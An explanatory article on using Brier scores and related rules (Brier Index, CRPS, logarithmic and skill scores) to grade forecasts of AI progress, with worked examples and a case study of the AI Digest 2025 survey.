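# Brier scores for forecasts of AI progress: how to judge a score when the randomness of progress is unknown

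## What a Brier score measures

A Brier score measures how close a set of probability forecasts came to what happened. It is the average squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave each event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Meteorologists devised the score for rain forecasts, and forecasting tournaments, medical statisticians and people who test AI systems now use it too.

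The Brier score is also a natural way to grade forecasts about AI progress, such as a 70% probability that some AI system will pass a given test before the end of the year. These scores are hard to interpret because AI progress is partly unpredictable, and nobody knows how unpredictable. A forecaster may get a high score, which is a bad one, because she judged poorly or because of events she could not have foreseen, and the score alone does not show how much each contributed.

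### The formula and its two versions

Take a yes/no question. Write f for the forecast, a probability between 0 and 1, and o for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score on that one question is (f − o)². Over N settled questions, meaning questions whose outcome is known, the Brier score is the mean:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

A forecaster who gives 70% to an event scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Squaring penalizes large misses disproportionately. A miss of 0.7 is a little over twice a miss of 0.3, but its penalty is more than five times as large.

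Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed his score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) because he wanted a way of checking forecasts that would not distort them. He complained that under existing systems a forecaster might "hedge", since it could be easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. He illustrated his score with ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Some members of the Bureau objected to the score after trying it on real six-hour rain forecasts, which Brier attributed partly to disillusionment at "finding so little ability to call for precipitation with much certainty".

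Those figures are on a different scale from the formula above. Brier added up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his score runs from 0 to 2. On a yes/no question the two gaps are always equal, so his score is exactly twice the modern one, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* shows algebraically. His 0.19 is 0.095 on the scale from 0 to 1. Some sites still use the old scale. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* of GJ Open, a public forecasting site, a 70% forecast on an event that happens scores 0.18 there, twice the 0.09 above. Readers can tell which version a source uses from the score it gives for always forecasting 50%, which is 0.25 on the modern scale and 0.5 on the old one.

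### Error and noise

Suppose that an event has a chance q of happening. With probability q the forecaster scores (1 − f)², and with probability 1 − q she scores f². Her expected score, the average over many such events, is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = f² − 2fq + q

and adding and subtracting q² turns this into

expected score = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, prove the same identity for a benchmark of AI forecasting agents. The term (f − q)² is the forecaster's error, the squared difference between her forecast f and the event's chance q. The term q(1 − q) is noise, which she cannot change because it does not depend on f. The noise is largest, at 0.25, when the chance is 50%. It is 0.21 at a chance of 70% and 0.09 at 10%, and it is zero only for events that are certain or impossible.

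Noise often adds much more to a Brier score than the forecaster's error does. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, compares two changes. If an event has a 10% chance and the forecaster says 20%, her error adds 0.01 to her expected score. If the chance itself rises from 10% to 20% and she forecasts it exactly both times, her expected score rises by 0.07, seven times as much, because the outcome is harder to predict.

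Hoessly points out that in medicine, nobody can observe an individual patient's true risk, only whether the patient fell ill. The chance q of an AI development can't be observed either, and it also depends on what information the forecaster has. An engineer who has seen the results of a training run may already know the answer to a question that is close to 50/50 for everyone outside the company. "Noise" therefore always means noise given some body of information. The noise floor, or irreducible noise, is the expected score of the best forecast anyone could make from that information.

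The same identity shows why a forecaster does best to report her true belief. With her belief b in place of q, she expects to score (f − b)² + b(1 − b). She controls only f, so she minimizes this by setting f = b. If she believes 70%, announcing either 90% to look bold or 50% to look cautious worsens her expected score by 0.04.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating what she believes. It is strictly proper, as the Brier score is, if no other forecast does equally well. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with the first attempt at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". They credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general idea, in 1956. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term "proper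 scoring rule" to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy.

Plausible rules can fail this test. *Scores FAQ*, from the large forecasting site Metaculus, considers a rule that awards the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened, with higher scores better. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the honest forecast of 17% earns 0.72 on average and a forecast of 5% earns 0.80, so a forecaster scores better by exaggerating. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the honest forecast has an expected score of 0.139, compared with 0.153 for a forecast of 5% and 0.157 for one of 30%.

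Metaculus publishes scores from a different proper rule, the logarithmic score, rather than Brier scores. The two rules differ most at the extremes. If a forecaster gives an event a 0% chance and it happens, the logarithmic score is in theory minus infinity, while the Brier score is 1, the worst possible. Hoessly discusses an event with a 10% chance, for which one model says 0% and another says 25%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.10 and 0.1125, so the 0% forecast scores better, because 0% is nearer to 10% than 25% is. This matters when scoring forecasts of unlikely but serious AI events, because the Brier score can favor a forecast that wrongly rules them out over one that overestimates their chance.

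### Reference points

A forecaster scores 0 only if she says 0% or 100% every time and is always right. If even one event was really uncertain and she gave its true chance, she cannot score 0. Hoessly regards an observed score of 0 as more likely to come from a mistake than from a perfect forecaster. In a forecasting test, the obvious suspicion is that the forecaster had already seen the answers.

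A forecaster who gives every question a 50% probability scores exactly 0.25, because the squared error is 0.25 whichever way each question resolves. Anyone who scores above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% every time. Scoring below 0.25 is not much of an achievement, though, and most sets of AI questions have more demanding baselines.

Forecasts drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 get an average Brier score of about 0.33. A forecast f scores (1 − f)² if the event happens and f² if it doesn't, and both average one third over that range, so the result is the same whether events happen or not. Guessing at random is therefore worse than always saying 50%, which scores 0.25. The difference of one twelfth comes from the scatter in the forecasts.

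A forecaster gets the worst possible score, 1, by being certain every time and wrong every time. Her forecasts are still very informative, because reversing all of them would give a score of 0.

### Ten questions about AI

Forecaster A answers ten yes/no questions about AI. She gives 20% to five events, two of which happen, and 70% to the other five, four of which happen. On the 20% questions, her squared error is 0.64 for each of the two events that happened and 0.04 for each of the three that did not, for a total of 1.40. On the 70% questions, it is 0.09 for each of the four events that happened and 0.49 for the one that did not, for a total of 0.85. Her Brier score is the average over all ten questions, 2.25 / 10 = 0.225.

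Is that good? It beats 0.25, but not by much. Whether it could have been a lot better depends on the chances behind the ten questions, which nobody observed. The identity gives her expected score under different assumptions about them:

| Chances of the events she put at 20% and at 70% | Her error | Noise | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 70%, exactly as she said | 0 | 0.185 | 0.185 |
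| 40% and 80% | 0.025 | 0.200 | 0.225 |
| 50% for all ten | 0.065 | 0.250 | 0.315 |
| 0% or 100%, to an insider who knew each answer | 0.225 | 0 | 0.225 |

If the first row is right, she forecast as well as her information allowed and had slightly bad luck. If the third row is right, her probabilities were well off and she was lucky. If the last row is right, everything she missed could have been known. Ten outcomes are too few to tell which row is right, and a single event can change her score noticeably. If one of the two surprises among the 20% questions had not happened, her score would have been 0.165.

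Scores on other questions are little help in judging a Brier score, because even perfect forecasts score differently on different questions. Hoessly ran simulations that set the true chances, then scored forecasts equal to those chances. With chances spread evenly between 0% and 100%, these perfect forecasts had a median score of 0.167. With chances bunched more towards the middle, the median was 0.20. For osteoporosis, which 7% of the people in the underlying health survey had, it was 0.054. When Hoessly added ten percentage points to every osteoporosis forecast, the forecasts still scored 0.064, far better than the 0.168 of perfect forecasts of who smokes.

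Gneiting and Raftery therefore hold that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Otherwise, a difference in scores may come partly from how predictable the events were, not just from the forecasters' skill. If Forecaster B scores 0.15 on ten other questions about AI, she may be better than A, or she may have had easier questions.

### The Brier Index

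The Brier score has a more mundane drawback too, which is that its unit is a squared probability and few people have a feeling for those. In March 2026 the organisation behind ForecastBench, a leaderboard that compares AI forecasters with people, switched its headline figure to a rescaled version. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

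On the Index, higher is better. Perfect foresight scores 100%, a constant forecast of 50% scores 50%, and certainty that is always wrong scores 0%. Forecaster A's Brier score of 0.225 becomes 52.6%. A forecaster who gave 52.6% to every event that happened and 47.4% to every event that did not would also get this score, which makes it easier to grasp than a Brier score of 0.225.

The Index is not the percentage of questions a forecaster got right. Forecaster A was on the correct side of 50% on seven questions out of ten, but her Index is far from 70%. In a more extreme example from Kučinskas and colleagues, a forecaster who gives 51% to everything that happens and 49% to everything that doesn't is on the correct side every time but has an Index of 51%.

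The rescaling also doesn't remove any noise. If A's probabilities had been exactly right, her expected Brier score of 0.185 would correspond to an Index of only about 57%. The rescaling also stretches the scale at the accurate end, so improving from 0.25 to 0.20 raises the Index by 5.3 points, while improving from 0.10 to 0.05 raises it by 9.3. This stretching affects trend lines. Kučinskas and colleagues fitted a straight line to the progress of AI forecasters and projected when the AIs would match superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments. Using the Index instead of the Brier score moved the projected date from March to May 2027 on the same data. Both dates now look late, judging by the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026.

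The original post also claimed that the Index, like the Brier score, was strictly proper. After readers objected, the three authors withdrew the claim on 5 March 2026. With a single question, the Index is 100% minus the distance between forecast and outcome, so it has the same fault as the rule in the die example. A forecaster who believes 70% expects an Index of 58% if she reports 70%, but 70% if she reports 100%.

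An honest forecast gives the best expected Brier score, but it may not give the best expected square root of that score, because the expected value of a square root is not the square root of the expected value. Only a linear rescaling, such as the doubling in Brier's original version, is sure to keep a rule proper. Over many independent questions, a forecaster's average score settles close to its expected value, and the incentive to misreport shrinks. In the paper's calculation, with ten independent questions that each had a 70% chance, the best forecast was already very close to 70%. The paper acknowledges that many forecasting questions are not independent, which is a real concern for questions about AI.

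The correction did not change the ranking on ForecastBench, because the organisers average the Brier scores before taking the square root, which preserves the order of the forecasters. Taking the square root for each question first would have ranked them by the average distance between forecast and outcome, which is not a proper scoring rule. Anyone who uses the leaderboard's history should still check which measure each file contains. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) points out that the leaderboard's data files hold Brier scores until 4 March 2026 and the Index from then on, under the same column names.

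## Setting the questions and computing the score

A Brier score is easy to calculate, but it is harder to decide exactly what the question is, which of a forecaster's answers to use and how to judge whether the event happened. Each choice can change the score, so it is best to make them all before the outcomes are known.

### From a claim to a question

The formula needs each outcome to be a 1 or a 0, and most public predictions about AI don't resolve that clearly. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection that grades such predictions after the fact, has plenty of examples. In October 2024 one person bet that a year later "we mostly don't use Adam anymore", referring to the standard algorithm for adjusting a model during training. The collection graded this "partially correct" because a rival algorithm had become popular. It graded Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter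 than any single human in 2025 "mostly false", but noted that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to judge.

Another person predicted that AI would reach 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, by the end of 2025. That was easy to settle, since the best score was 37.2%, but the prediction came without a probability. Of the predictions about 2025 that the collection grades, only one included everything needed to compute a Brier score. It gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. None did, so the forecast scores 0.36.

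A question that anyone can score specifies an event, a deadline and a source that will settle it. The simplest kind sets a threshold, such as "Will any AI system score above 80% on SWE-bench Verified by 31 December 2025, according to a named leaderboard?" SWE-bench Verified is a test of fixing real software problems. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best result at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the answer was yes, but it would have been no with a threshold of 82%. The threshold also affects how noisy the question is, as a later section explains.

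The other two kinds of question ask for a number or a date. For example, Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* includes the question "What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?" FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. Number and date questions avoid an arbitrary threshold, but they need a different score.

### Scoring numbers and dates

The usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. A forecaster who gives a full probability distribution for a number has implicitly answered a yes/no question at every possible threshold, namely whether the result will be at or below it. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores on all those questions. Write F(x) for her probability that the result is at most x, and y for the actual result. Then

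CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the result is at most x and 0 otherwise. Like the Brier score, the CRPS is strictly proper, as Waghmare and Ziegel note.

Suppose that a forecaster thinks a benchmark score will end the year at 50%, 60%, 70% or 80%, each with a 25% chance, and it ends at 70%. Below 50 and above 80 she was certain and right, so those thresholds add nothing. The rest add up as follows:

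| Thresholds | Her probability that the result is at or below them | Outcome | Squared gap | Squared gap × 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60 | 25% | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.625 |
| 60 to 70 | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 70 to 80 | 75% | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.625 |

Her CRPS is 3.75 percentage points. If she had forecast exactly 60%, it would have been 10 points, because the CRPS of a single-number forecast is its distance from the outcome.

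Dividing the CRPS by the width of the range gives an average Brier score. Hers is 0.0375 over the whole scale from 0 to 100, and 0.125 over the 30 points where she was unsure. A wider range includes more easy thresholds, which makes the average look better, so an average CRPS means little without its range and isn't comparable with a Brier score on ordinary yes/no questions. The undivided CRPS is in the units of the question, so scores in percentage points, days and billions of dollars can't sensibly be averaged together until they are rescaled.

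Forecasts of dates are scored the same way, with days in place of percentage points. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, plot the average Brier score against the threshold, and the area under the curve is the CRPS. The plot is useful because it can show that one forecaster is better on near dates and another on distant ones.

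Metaculus uses a different proper scoring rule for questions with numeric answers. It counts only the probability density the forecaster put on the actual result, so probability placed near the result earns no credit. Metaculus surveyed its users on whether to change the rule, and kept it. Many disliked the lack of credit for near misses, but others found CRPS-type scores unintuitive for forecasts with two peaks.

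Some analysts turn a numeric forecast into yes/no questions at a few thresholds and score each one. This is fine for computing a score, but the questions are not separate pieces of evidence, because one surprising result affects the scores on all of them.

### Which forecast counts

Forecasters change their minds, and the scorer has to choose which version to grade. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days. A forecaster says 40% for the first 50 days, 70% for the next 30 and 95% for the last 20, and the event happens at the end. Her first forecast scores 0.36 and her last 0.0025. Weighting each forecast by how long it stood gives

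0.5 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.0025 = 0.2075

All three numbers are correct Brier scores for the same person on the same question. The score for her last forecast is the least informative about her foresight, because the answer may be nearly public by then. The score for her first forecast reflects what she knew in advance but not how well she followed the news.

Most forecasting sites use the time-weighted average. Metaculus chose it because it wants forecasts to stay current for the people who read them. It acknowledges that someone who forgets to update gets a poor score even if her judgment was good. The site has considered scoring only the forecast that stands when a question is 10% of the way through its life, or the last one made before users can see the crowd's forecast. Scoring at a fixed moment like this is better for judging whether someone foresaw AI progress. Anyone who publishes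 such a score should say how far ahead of the deadline that moment was.

### Skipped questions and group forecasts

Forecasters also leave questions blank. If the scorer ignores the blanks, a forecaster can improve her average by answering only easy questions. *Scoring Rules*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, says that scoring people against the community's average, as GJ Open does, encourages them to answer only where they think they know more than the community.

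Very short records can also distort rankings. When Metaculus first ranked users by how much they beat other forecasters on the same questions, the apparent winners had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. The site then required at least 30 questions, and the new winners had all answered between 30 and 40. Finally, it brought every record shorter than 40 questions up to 40 by adding imaginary questions with a score of 0, which is the score for doing as well as the other forecasters did on average.

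That solution does not carry over directly to the Brier score, where 0 is perfect, because entering 0 for a blank would make skipping every question the best strategy. A neutral entry is 0.25, the score for saying 50%. A better one is the score of the crowd's forecast on that question, which adjusts for how hard the question was. With 0.25, people lose by skipping easy questions and gain by skipping hard ones.

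For a group, the scorer can average the members' scores or score their combined forecast, and the results differ. Take three forecasters who say 30%, 60% and 90% about an event that happens. They score 0.49, 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.22. Their average forecast is 60%, which scores 0.16. This is a general identity:

average of the individual scores = score of the average forecast + variance of the forecasts

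Here the variance is 0.06. The average forecast can therefore never score worse than its members do on average, and its advantage grows as they disagree more. A good crowd score doesn't show that a typical member forecast well. The guarantee doesn't apply to the median, which many surveys use because a few extreme answers hardly affect it.

### Early settlement

Many questions about AI ask whether something will happen by a deadline. These questions can settle yes on any day up to the deadline but can settle no only when it arrives, so scoring the settled ones before then gives a sample skewed toward yes.

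Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster gives an honest 30% to an event happening by the end of 2030. If it happens in 2026, she scores 0.49. Her expected score over all outcomes is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Now suppose there are 100 such questions and the risk is constant over the five years. About seven of the events happen in 2026. An analyst who scores every settled question at the end of that year finds only yeses and gives the forecaster 0.49, although her probabilities were exactly right. Scoring early can also help a forecaster. An honest 80% forecast has an expected score of 0.16, but an early yes scores 0.04.

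Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact chance of each. At every check before the last deadline, the events happened more often than her forecasts implied. Lehmann then examined 435,259 real forecasts on 2,018 Metaculus questions that had settled by August 2024. Only 35 of the questions had later deadlines, among them one on whether the Taliban would take the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Although those 35 were 1.7% of the questions, including them raised the frequency of events, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. Collections of AI questions with deadlines in 2030 or later may contain a far larger share of such questions.

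The simplest remedy is to score only questions whose deadlines have passed, leaving out even those that settled early. This throws away data and can mean waiting years. A better remedy, if the scorer can still influence the questions, is to ask for the chance that the event happens by the end of each year. At the end of 2026, every question then has a forecast for 2026 and an outcome, whether or not the event has happened. For older forecasts, Lehmann suggests filling in the years with an assumption such as a constant yearly risk. In the example, 30% over five years becomes 6.9% a year. This assumption is doubtful for AI because a forecaster who expects capabilities to build up would put most of her 30% in the later years.

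A similar fix works for full date forecasts. Taggart and colleagues simulated 10,000 products that fail at random times, with several forecasters whose true ranking they knew. Two forecasters had the same information, but one used it correctly and the other always predicted failures too early. When Taggart and colleagues scored only the products that had failed in the first four months, about 21% of the total, the forecaster who predicted too early scored better, with a CRPS of 0.237 against 0.315. They then included every product and counted only thresholds up to a cut-off, where it is clear whether each product had failed. With a six-month cut-off, the forecaster who used the information correctly scored better, with 0.232 against 0.275.

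Time-weighted scores also need a safeguard for questions that settle early. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening this year and, if it doesn't, a 20% chance next year. This year, the honest forecast that it will happen by the end of next year is 36%. If the scorer averages only over the time that the question was open, this year's forecast gets full weight when the event happens this year and half weight otherwise. The forecaster then does best by saying 47%. Metaculus prevents this by always averaging up to the scheduled closing date and entering a score of 0 for the days after an early settlement. This year's forecast then gets half the weight whatever happens, and 36% is again the best forecast. With Brier scores, any fixed entry for those days would work, though 0.25 is closer in meaning to Metaculus's 0.

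Early settlement can also change the forecasts themselves. If forecasters get their reward as soon as a question settles, an impatient forecaster cares more about the outcome that brings the reward sooner. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, prove that this creates an incentive to overstate the chance of an early event, even under a proper scoring rule. They looked for the effect among 202 Metaculus forecasters, using only questions whose deadlines had passed. Among events that forecasters put at 25%, 23.2% of those with a fixed date happened, compared with only 17.1% of those that could happen at any time before a deadline. The difference remained after Hoga and Lehmann adjusted for topic and compared forecasts made by the same person.

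Impatience may not explain all of it. Under their formula, a forecaster who believes 17.1% will say 25% only if she values an early reward at least 60% more than a late one. Some forecasters may instead overrate the chance of dramatic change. Holding every reward until the deadline would remove the incentive in their model, but people would have to wait years for a result. Scoring early yeses makes forecasts look too low, while rewarding them early makes forecasts too high, so a set of questions with both problems could look accurate by accident.

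### Contested and void outcomes

People sometimes cannot agree on whether an event happened. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which asked machine-learning researchers how many years it would take until AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do each of 32 narrow tasks. In February 2023 an analyst scored the median answers as forecasts of what AI would be able to do five and a half years after the survey. He gave each task the highest probability whose date had passed, or 10% if none had, and judged that AI could do 10 of the 32 tasks by then, with a plausible range of 7 to 15.

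He first published a Brier score of 0.19. After readers objected, he changed two verdicts, counting beating the best StarCraft players as not achieved and explaining the moves in a computer game as achieved, and the score became 0.21. The StarCraft verdict made no difference, because the forecast was 50%, which scores 0.25 either way. The whole change came from explaining the moves, which the researchers had put at 10%. Its squared error went from 0.01 to 0.81, which adds 0.025 to the average of 32 questions. Another reader pointed to a chatbot, released just after the cut-off, that could write a good high-school essay. Counting that as well would have raised the score to 0.24, so debatable verdicts could move it from a respectable 0.19 almost to the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

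The survey's forecasts were hard to score partly because of the wording. Respondents forecast when a task would be "feasible", meaning that a leading lab could do it within a year if it tried, but the analyst could only check what labs had publicly done. For instance, no AI had beaten people at Angry Birds, probably because no lab had seriously tried. Asking what will have happened publicly is less interesting than asking what will be possible, but the outcome is clearer.

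Judges make mistakes even when the wording is clear. If they get 5% of outcomes wrong, a forecaster who is certain and right every time scores 0.05 instead of 0. A scorer can reduce the effect of these mistakes by naming the judge and the source in advance, and by publishing the score under each defensible verdict. The figures above can be used to calculate these scores for the 2016 survey.

A void question, one the judge cancels, has no outcome to score. Dropping it is harmless if the reason for canceling it had nothing to do with the answer. Medical statisticians have the same difficulty with patients who leave a study early. They usually give the remaining patients extra weight, and *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) derives this weighted Brier score from a proper rule. But *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025) points out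 that the standard weights can mislead if patients leave for reasons connected to their health. Similarly, if the maintainers of an AI benchmark retire it because models have nearly solved it, dropping the question removes a case of fast progress.

### The AI Digest survey of 2025

The AI Digest survey shows most of these choices at work. AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, ran it with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. As Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, explain, it was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents after filtering. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI. They answered questions about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reported these results for the questions with numeric answers:

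| Question | Value when people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
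| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median benchmark forecasts look good, apart from Cybench and perhaps OSWorld, but actual revenue was almost twice the median forecast. Part of the reason was the outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an August 2024 number for OpenAI. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. However, many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, who finished third, underestimated revenue too. She wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too bullish about benchmarks and much too bearish about revenue.

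These medians can't give an informative Brier score, because a median is a 50% forecast at one threshold, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens. The CRPS needs each person's whole distribution, or at least a range, and fewer than half of the respondents gave a usable range (149 of 380 for RE-Bench). Respondents were supposed to be 80% sure that their ranges contained the result. About 87% of the ranges did on RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, but only 58% did on revenue. The 111 people who gave a range for revenue were all forecasting the same number, so their misses count as a single surprise.

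The nearly perfect FrontierMath median of 40% also combines forecasts made with different information. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast from before the announcement was around 30% below the final result, and the median from after it was around 10% above. Of the 413 people on the leaderboard, 138 forecast before o3 and 275 after it, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Comparing the two groups directly would be unfair to the first, which had less information.

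Settling the benchmark questions was also messier than the table shows. The RE-Bench result covers five of the seven tasks. The 24% for o3 on FrontierMath came from OpenAI's tests, while the final result came from Epoch AI's tests, on which o3 had scored about 19%. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and Epoch AI later revised the published final figure from 66.3% to 72.6%.

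Four yes/no questions can take a Brier score. They asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk from its models in four areas during 2025:

| Risk area | Median probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, from medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.1225 |
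| Persuasion, from medium to high | 40% | Void | none |

The average of the three squared errors is 0.2575, slightly worse than always saying 50%. This doesn't show that the respondents' forecasts were less informed than a coin flip. Even if the three medians were exactly right and the questions were independent, the expected score would be 0.226, and the possible scores would run from 0.124 to 0.424. If the weapons question had settled no and the others had settled as they did, the score would have been 0.124.

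The outcomes are still weak evidence that the medians were too low. If the medians were right and the questions independent, the chance of all three events happening was 12%. If each event had a 90% chance, it was 73%, about six times as high. But one company rated similar models in all three areas, so the outcomes probably moved together, and if they did so completely, the ratio falls to three. Three questions are too few to show whether the respondents were better or worse than someone who always says 50%.

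The cancelled question alone could have decided whether the average score beat always saying 50%. The organisers cancelled it because OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025. Arguably the answer was no, since the rating never rose to high. A no would have lowered the average to 0.233, better than always saying 50%, while a yes would have raised it to 0.283. The questions measured OpenAI's reporting as well as its models, and Epoch AI thinks some respondents expected the company to play down the risks.

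### Confident misses

The scorer also has to choose between the Brier score and the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it 2% and another gave it 0.1%. Their Brier scores are 0.960 and 0.998, which are almost the same, but their logarithmic scores are 3.9 and 6.9. In an average over 100 questions, the second forecaster's miss adds 0.01 to the Brier score and 0.069 to the logarithmic score.

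Machete's *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) shows that the Brier score treats overestimates and underestimates of the same size alike, while the logarithmic score prefers the more cautious of the two. If an event has a 90% chance, a forecast of 98% has a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 81% because it is closer to the truth, but the 81% forecast has the better expected logarithmic score (0.36 against 0.41, where lower is better). Two proper rules can therefore rank the same forecasters in opposite orders even when luck plays no part, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that no amount of data removes the disagreement. This means that someone who chooses the rule after seeing the results can sometimes choose which forecaster wins.

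Metaculus prefers the logarithmic rule because it wants to reward good forecasts of unlikely but important events, which is a strong reason to use it for forecasts about AI disasters or sudden leaps in capability. But under this rule, one wrongly judged outcome can make a forecaster's score much worse. Suppose a forecaster gives 99.9% to the correct answer every time, and the judge gets 5% of the outcomes wrong. Her Brier score is 0.05, a fifth of the score for always saying 50%. Her logarithmic score is 0.35, half of the score for always saying 50%, and nearly all of it comes from the judge's mistakes. When outcomes are as debatable as those of the 2016 survey, the Brier score is the safer choice.

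## Choosing a baseline

Forecaster A's Brier score of 0.225 means little without something to compare it with. Weather forecasters distinguish accuracy, which is how close the forecasts came to what happened, from skill, which is how much closer they came than a simple baseline forecast would have. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, a guide from an Australian weather and climate research center, lists the usual baselines: random chance, the latest observation carried forward, and the long-run frequency of the event. For AI questions, the baseline could also be a continuation of the recent trend or the price on a prediction market.

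### The skill score

The skill score expresses the comparison as one number:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

The forecaster's and the baseline's Brier scores must come from the same questions. A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, and one who only matches the baseline gets 0. The skill score can be negative, with no lower limit. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for weather forecasters, says that if it is negative, one might as well use the baseline instead.

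Here is forecaster A against three baselines. The score for trend extrapolation is an assumption, since her ten questions are invented.

| Baseline | Baseline's Brier score | A's score minus the baseline's | A's skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | −0.025 | +0.10 |
| Always 60%, the share of her ten events that happened | 0.24 | −0.015 | +0.06 |
| Trend extrapolation | 0.20 | +0.025 | −0.125 |

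The same forecasts are 10% better than one baseline, 6% better than another and 12.5% worse than the third. Anyone who picks the baseline after seeing the scores can choose whether the forecasts look good or bad, so evaluators should pick it before the outcomes are known.

A skill score is the forecaster's gain over the baseline as a share of the gain that a perfect score would bring. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, objects that a perfect score is usually out of reach. Suppose A's events really had the chances she gave them, so that the best possible expected score was 0.185. Her gain over the 50% baseline was 0.025, which is 10% of the gain needed for a perfect score (0.25) but 38% of the gain expected from the best possible forecast (0.065). Wheatcroft would prefer the second figure, but doubts that it will ever be available, because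 calculating it requires the score of the best possible forecast.

Wheatcroft also objects that the ratio is biased in small samples. He uses mean squared error to compare two equally good forecasting systems whose errors are normally distributed. Their skill score should average 0, but over N forecasts it averages 1 − N/(N − 2), which is −0.25 for ten forecasts and −0.02 for a hundred. This is because a lucky run for the baseline can make the denominator very small and the skill score hugely negative, while an unlucky run can't push the skill score above 1. He finds that Brier skill scores are biased too, and recommends the difference between the two systems' Brier scores, which is unbiased. The table above therefore gives both the skill score and the difference.

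### Always saying 50%

The 50% baseline represents someone who knows nothing, not even whether events of this kind are common or rare. Beating it shows only that the forecaster knows something.

A dispute over Metaculus shows how little we learn from comparing forecasts with a constant 50%. A critic called the site's forecasts on yes/no questions about AI "near chance", citing a Brier score of 0.237. Metaculus replied that this figure covered only a small subset. On all 64 resolved yes/no questions about AI, the community's forecast scored 0.207, and a version weighted towards users with good records scored 0.182. The skill scores relative to a constant 50% forecast are 0.17 and 0.27, compared with 0.05 for the subset. Metaculus added that even a forecaster who knew the exact chances would score worse than 0.207 on events with chances between 30% and 70%.

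That is fair evidence that the community wasn't just guessing, but it doesn't show whether the community knew much beyond how often such events happen. If 30% of the 64 events had happened, a person who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21, and the community's score would have been about 1% better.

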